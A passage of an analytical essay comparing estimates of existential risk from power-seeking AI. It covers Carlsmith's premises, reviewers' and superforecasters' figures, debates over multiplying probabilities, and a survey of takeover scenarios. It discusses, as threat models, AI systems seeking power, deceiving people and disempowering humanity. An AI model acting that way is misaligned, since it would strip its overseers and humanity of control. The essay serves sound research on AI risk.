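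The disempowerment premise doesn't explain much of the disagreement among most of the reviewers either. Thorstad and the computer scientist give it far lower probabilities than everyone else, but the other ten range from 20 to 95 percent. Replacing Carlsmith's figure for this premise with each of theirs would give totals between 2.6 and 12.2 percent, while their own overall estimates run from 0.4 percent to more than 77 percent. Most of that spread comes from the other premises. David Wallace, for example, thinks disempowerment is likely once the damage has occurred, but gives only a 10 percent chance that APS systems will be possible by 2070.

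Some reviewers were also optimistic about different premises. The anonymous engineer expected warning shots and feedback to prevent costly failures, and gave those failures a 10 percent chance. If they happened anyway, the engineer thought disempowerment 90 percent likely, because the safeguards would already have failed. Aschenbrenner thought costly failures 65 percent likely, but gave disempowerment only a 20 percent chance if they happened, because he expected people to correct AI systems that had already done damage. Comparing the fifth column alone would make the engineer look more pessimistic, but the engineer's estimate for the fourth and fifth premises together is 9 percent, compared with Aschenbrenner's 13 percent.

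No reviewer split the disempowerment figure by capability, but their comments give some indication of how it would divide. Aschenbrenner's 20 percent must come largely from sudden runaway improvement or widespread deception, since he thought correction would otherwise be fairly easy. Soares had extremely powerful systems in mind, so his 95 percent is little evidence about weaker ones. Levinstein wanted more attention to people handing AI power voluntarily, which would raise b as well as a.

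### Which premise separates Thorstad from Carlsmith

Thorstad's overall estimate is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. His 0.5 percent probability for disempowerment seems the natural explanation, given what he later published about that premise. Swapping one probability at a time between the two estimates can test this.

| Change | Resulting total |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain with Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment | about 0.06% |
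| Carlsmith's chain with Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty | about 0.01% |
| Thorstad's chain with Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment | about 0.002% |
| Thorstad's chain with Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty | about 0.009% |

Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree most about alignment difficulty. Their credences differ by a factor of 400 on that premise, 80 on disempowerment, 4 on incentives and about 2 on costly failures. Thorstad's doubts about disempowerment would be enough on their own to make the risk very small, but if he adopted Carlsmith's 40 percent for that premise, his estimate of the risk would still be about 1 in 57,000.

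Even a convincing demonstration that human-level AI could disempower humanity would settle only part of their disagreement, because Thorstad also asked in his review for a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all. He later set out five challenges for mathematical theorems meant to show this, including a theorem that Soares proved with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. These objections apply to superhuman systems too.

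Thorstad is very confident, though, in giving alignment difficulty a credence of only 0.1 percent, when the other reviewers who answered gave it 15 to 90 percent. If he gave it even 5 percent and changed nothing else, his total would rise fiftyfold, but still only to about 0.001 percent.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, about the same premises. Twenty-one of them first read the report and answered alone, in a survey much like the other reviewers'. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers. Some other superforecasters joined at this stage. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's final forecasts. Carlsmith published the results in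 October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Product so far | Superforecasters (2023) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Costly failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
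| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters almost agree with Carlsmith through the fourth premise. Multiplying their medians gives a 10 percent chance that misaligned power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with his 14 percent. The premise that matters most for them, though not for Thorstad, is disempowerment, which they put at 5 percent and Carlsmith puts at 40. Using their figure would lower Carlsmith's total to 0.6 percent, the same as in the decisive case with superhuman AI ruled out. Using his figure would raise their total from 0.2 to 1.7 percent.

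The superforecasters may have given disempowerment a low probability, conditional on the first four premises, because they were imagining weaker AI. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40 percent, half the chance they gave APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds are defined differently, but he isn't sure this justifies so large a gap. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that AI stays short of AGI in about half of the worlds with APS systems. Suppose the same is true where the first four premises hold, and that AI disempowers humanity only if it reaches AGI. The chance of disempowerment in the AGI worlds would then be 10 percent, still a quarter of Carlsmith's figure. Differences in expected capability could therefore explain part of the gap between the disempowerment estimates, but probably not most of it, unless the superforecasters also thought that AI far beyond AGI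 was very unlikely.

Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers, but not far. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, their record is less well established for questions about the distant future, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to put the risk lower than he did. He accepted that he had to move a little, because a higher number from them would have made him more confident. He was less inclined to defer on the last premise, which he considers partly a matter of ethics. That seems fair, but disempowerment is an empirical question, and they disagree with him more about it.

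The forecasters' direct answer for the whole argument was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians. In a separate question, they gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying that by their 40 percent for AGI gives 2.4 percent, although over a much longer period. A product of medians need not match any forecaster's own calculation, because the median forecaster may be a different person on each premise. But such a gap would also appear if splitting the argument into premises makes the answer too low.

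### Whether multiplying premises makes the answer too low

Soares objected to the whole method because someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain about each step will tend to give it a probability near one half. Six such steps multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.5 percent, and three multiply to 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, so Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of premises. His example of the mistake is the forecaster Nate Silver's stage-by-stage analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination.

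Soares recommends correcting this bias by letting later probabilities become extreme. If the first few stages have come true, some underlying cause probably makes the later ones likely too. Superhuman AI could be such a cause. Suppose that, given Carlsmith's first three premises, vastly superhuman AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving. Suppose also that trillion-dollar failures are 95 percent likely if it does and 35 percent likely if it doesn't, which averages to his 65 percent. Once the failures have happened, the chance that AI is vastly superhuman rises from 50 to 73 percent. Using a and b from the decisive case, the probability of the disempowerment premise should then rise from 40 to 56 percent, which brings the total to 7.2 percent. This correction would also make the estimate more dependent on superhuman AI.

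Carlsmith tried rephrasing the argument as a series of ways in which things might turn out fine. Soares replied that this doesn't help, because survival then needs only one of six things to go right, and someone moderately uncertain about each, at 50 percent, would put the chance of survival at 63 in 64. He suggested also listing conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. His example gave a 50 percent chance that humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, a 75 percent chance that alignment is fairly easy and a 60 percent chance that the research culture is competent, which together give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own estimates and were meant only to show how much the framing matters.

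In a related criticism, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to think about one system or group of systems, although avoiding catastrophe requires reaching a state in which no developer deploys a system that disempowers humanity. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5 percent chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. Lifland argued that people are reluctant to give premises very high probabilities, even where the number of developers justifies them.

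Lifland's argument is strongest if AI is vastly superhuman, because one careless developer could then doom everybody, whereas a lone human-level system would probably be defeated. The argument therefore raises *a* much more than *b*.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do have many independent parts. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats you, where multiplying the probabilities is correct. The skill is to split an argument into premises whose uncertainties are independent, and to make any common cause a separate premise. He thought three premises were close to the minimum, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. The difficulty of alignment also seemed to him largely unrelated to when AI arrives or how well society responds. In a comment on *Draft report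 on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

He also questioned the survival example, because people might survive even if not all three of its conditions were met. He replied to Lifland that aiming for a good future was too broad a target, because it would bring in human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state in which nobody deploys disempowering systems.

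The reviewers' answers suggest that the bias is real but modest for people with high estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. Soares's six multiply to 69 percent, but he had reached 77 percent with three premises and thought even that was too low. Lifland's product and his overall figure are both 30 percent. Part of any gap may come from catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. Lifland thought that including these would raise his own total to 35 or 40 percent.

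A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that an estimate of 5 percent means being 95 percent confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to them like "an awful lot of confidence". A low estimate is also a bold claim, but that doesn't show it is wrong, since people are rightly more than 95 percent confident that many specific disasters won't happen.

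If multiplying the premises' probabilities lowered the probability of every scenario by the same proportion, the total would be too small but the fraction that depends on superhuman AI would stay the same. The fraction changes only if the missing common cause is more closely connected with some levels of AI than with others. Carlsmith suggested that the common cause might be a fast or concentrated takeoff, general civilisational incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about things in general. Incompetence would raise the risk from AI at any level. A fast takeoff would matter mostly because it leads more quickly to systems that people can't resist. Carlsmith said he hoped to try versions of the argument built around such factors, with a substantial risk remaining even when a given factor was absent. Those versions would show how far his estimate depends on takeoff much more clearly than the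 six premises do.

### Which scenarios researchers found likely

A survey from before Carlsmith's report comes closer to measuring this directly. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Of these researchers, 75 replied, and the three published the results in 2021.

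- In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.
- In a scenario from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these later fail catastrophically.
- In another of Christiano's, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
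- AI makes a war between people worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI takes control. The mean estimate for each of the five was between 15 and 18 percent, so the scenario with a single fast-rising superintelligence accounted for only about a third of the probability respondents gave to misaligned AI. Since their first year in the field, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for that scenario, though perhaps only because other scenarios had come to seem likelier.

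Researchers who worried about misaligned AI in 2020 were therefore not relying mainly on Bostrom's best-known scenario. But the survey doesn't provide a value for s, because its "Superintelligence" scenario combines a high level of capability with a fast takeoff and a single winner. Christiano's scenarios leave out the fast takeoff and the single winner, but the AI systems in them might still be far above human level by the end. The result supports Carlsmith's claim that the danger doesn't require a dramatic takeoff, but it doesn't show whether the danger requires superhuman AI.

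The medians also don't show how much the respondents disagreed. For every scenario, including "other", at least one person gave 70 percent or more. Half of the respondents gave the "Superintelligence" scenario between 5 and 20 percent, and the typical respondent rated their confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Later work has measured the size of the disagreement more than the scenarios behind it. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI to find short-term events that would change their minds about existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Many participants said their changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. Like Carlsmith's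 5 percent, these totals don't show how much of the risk comes from superhuman AI. Two people at 20 percent could respond very differently to learning that AI will level off near the best humans, and finding out would require asking each of them what risk they would expect in that case.
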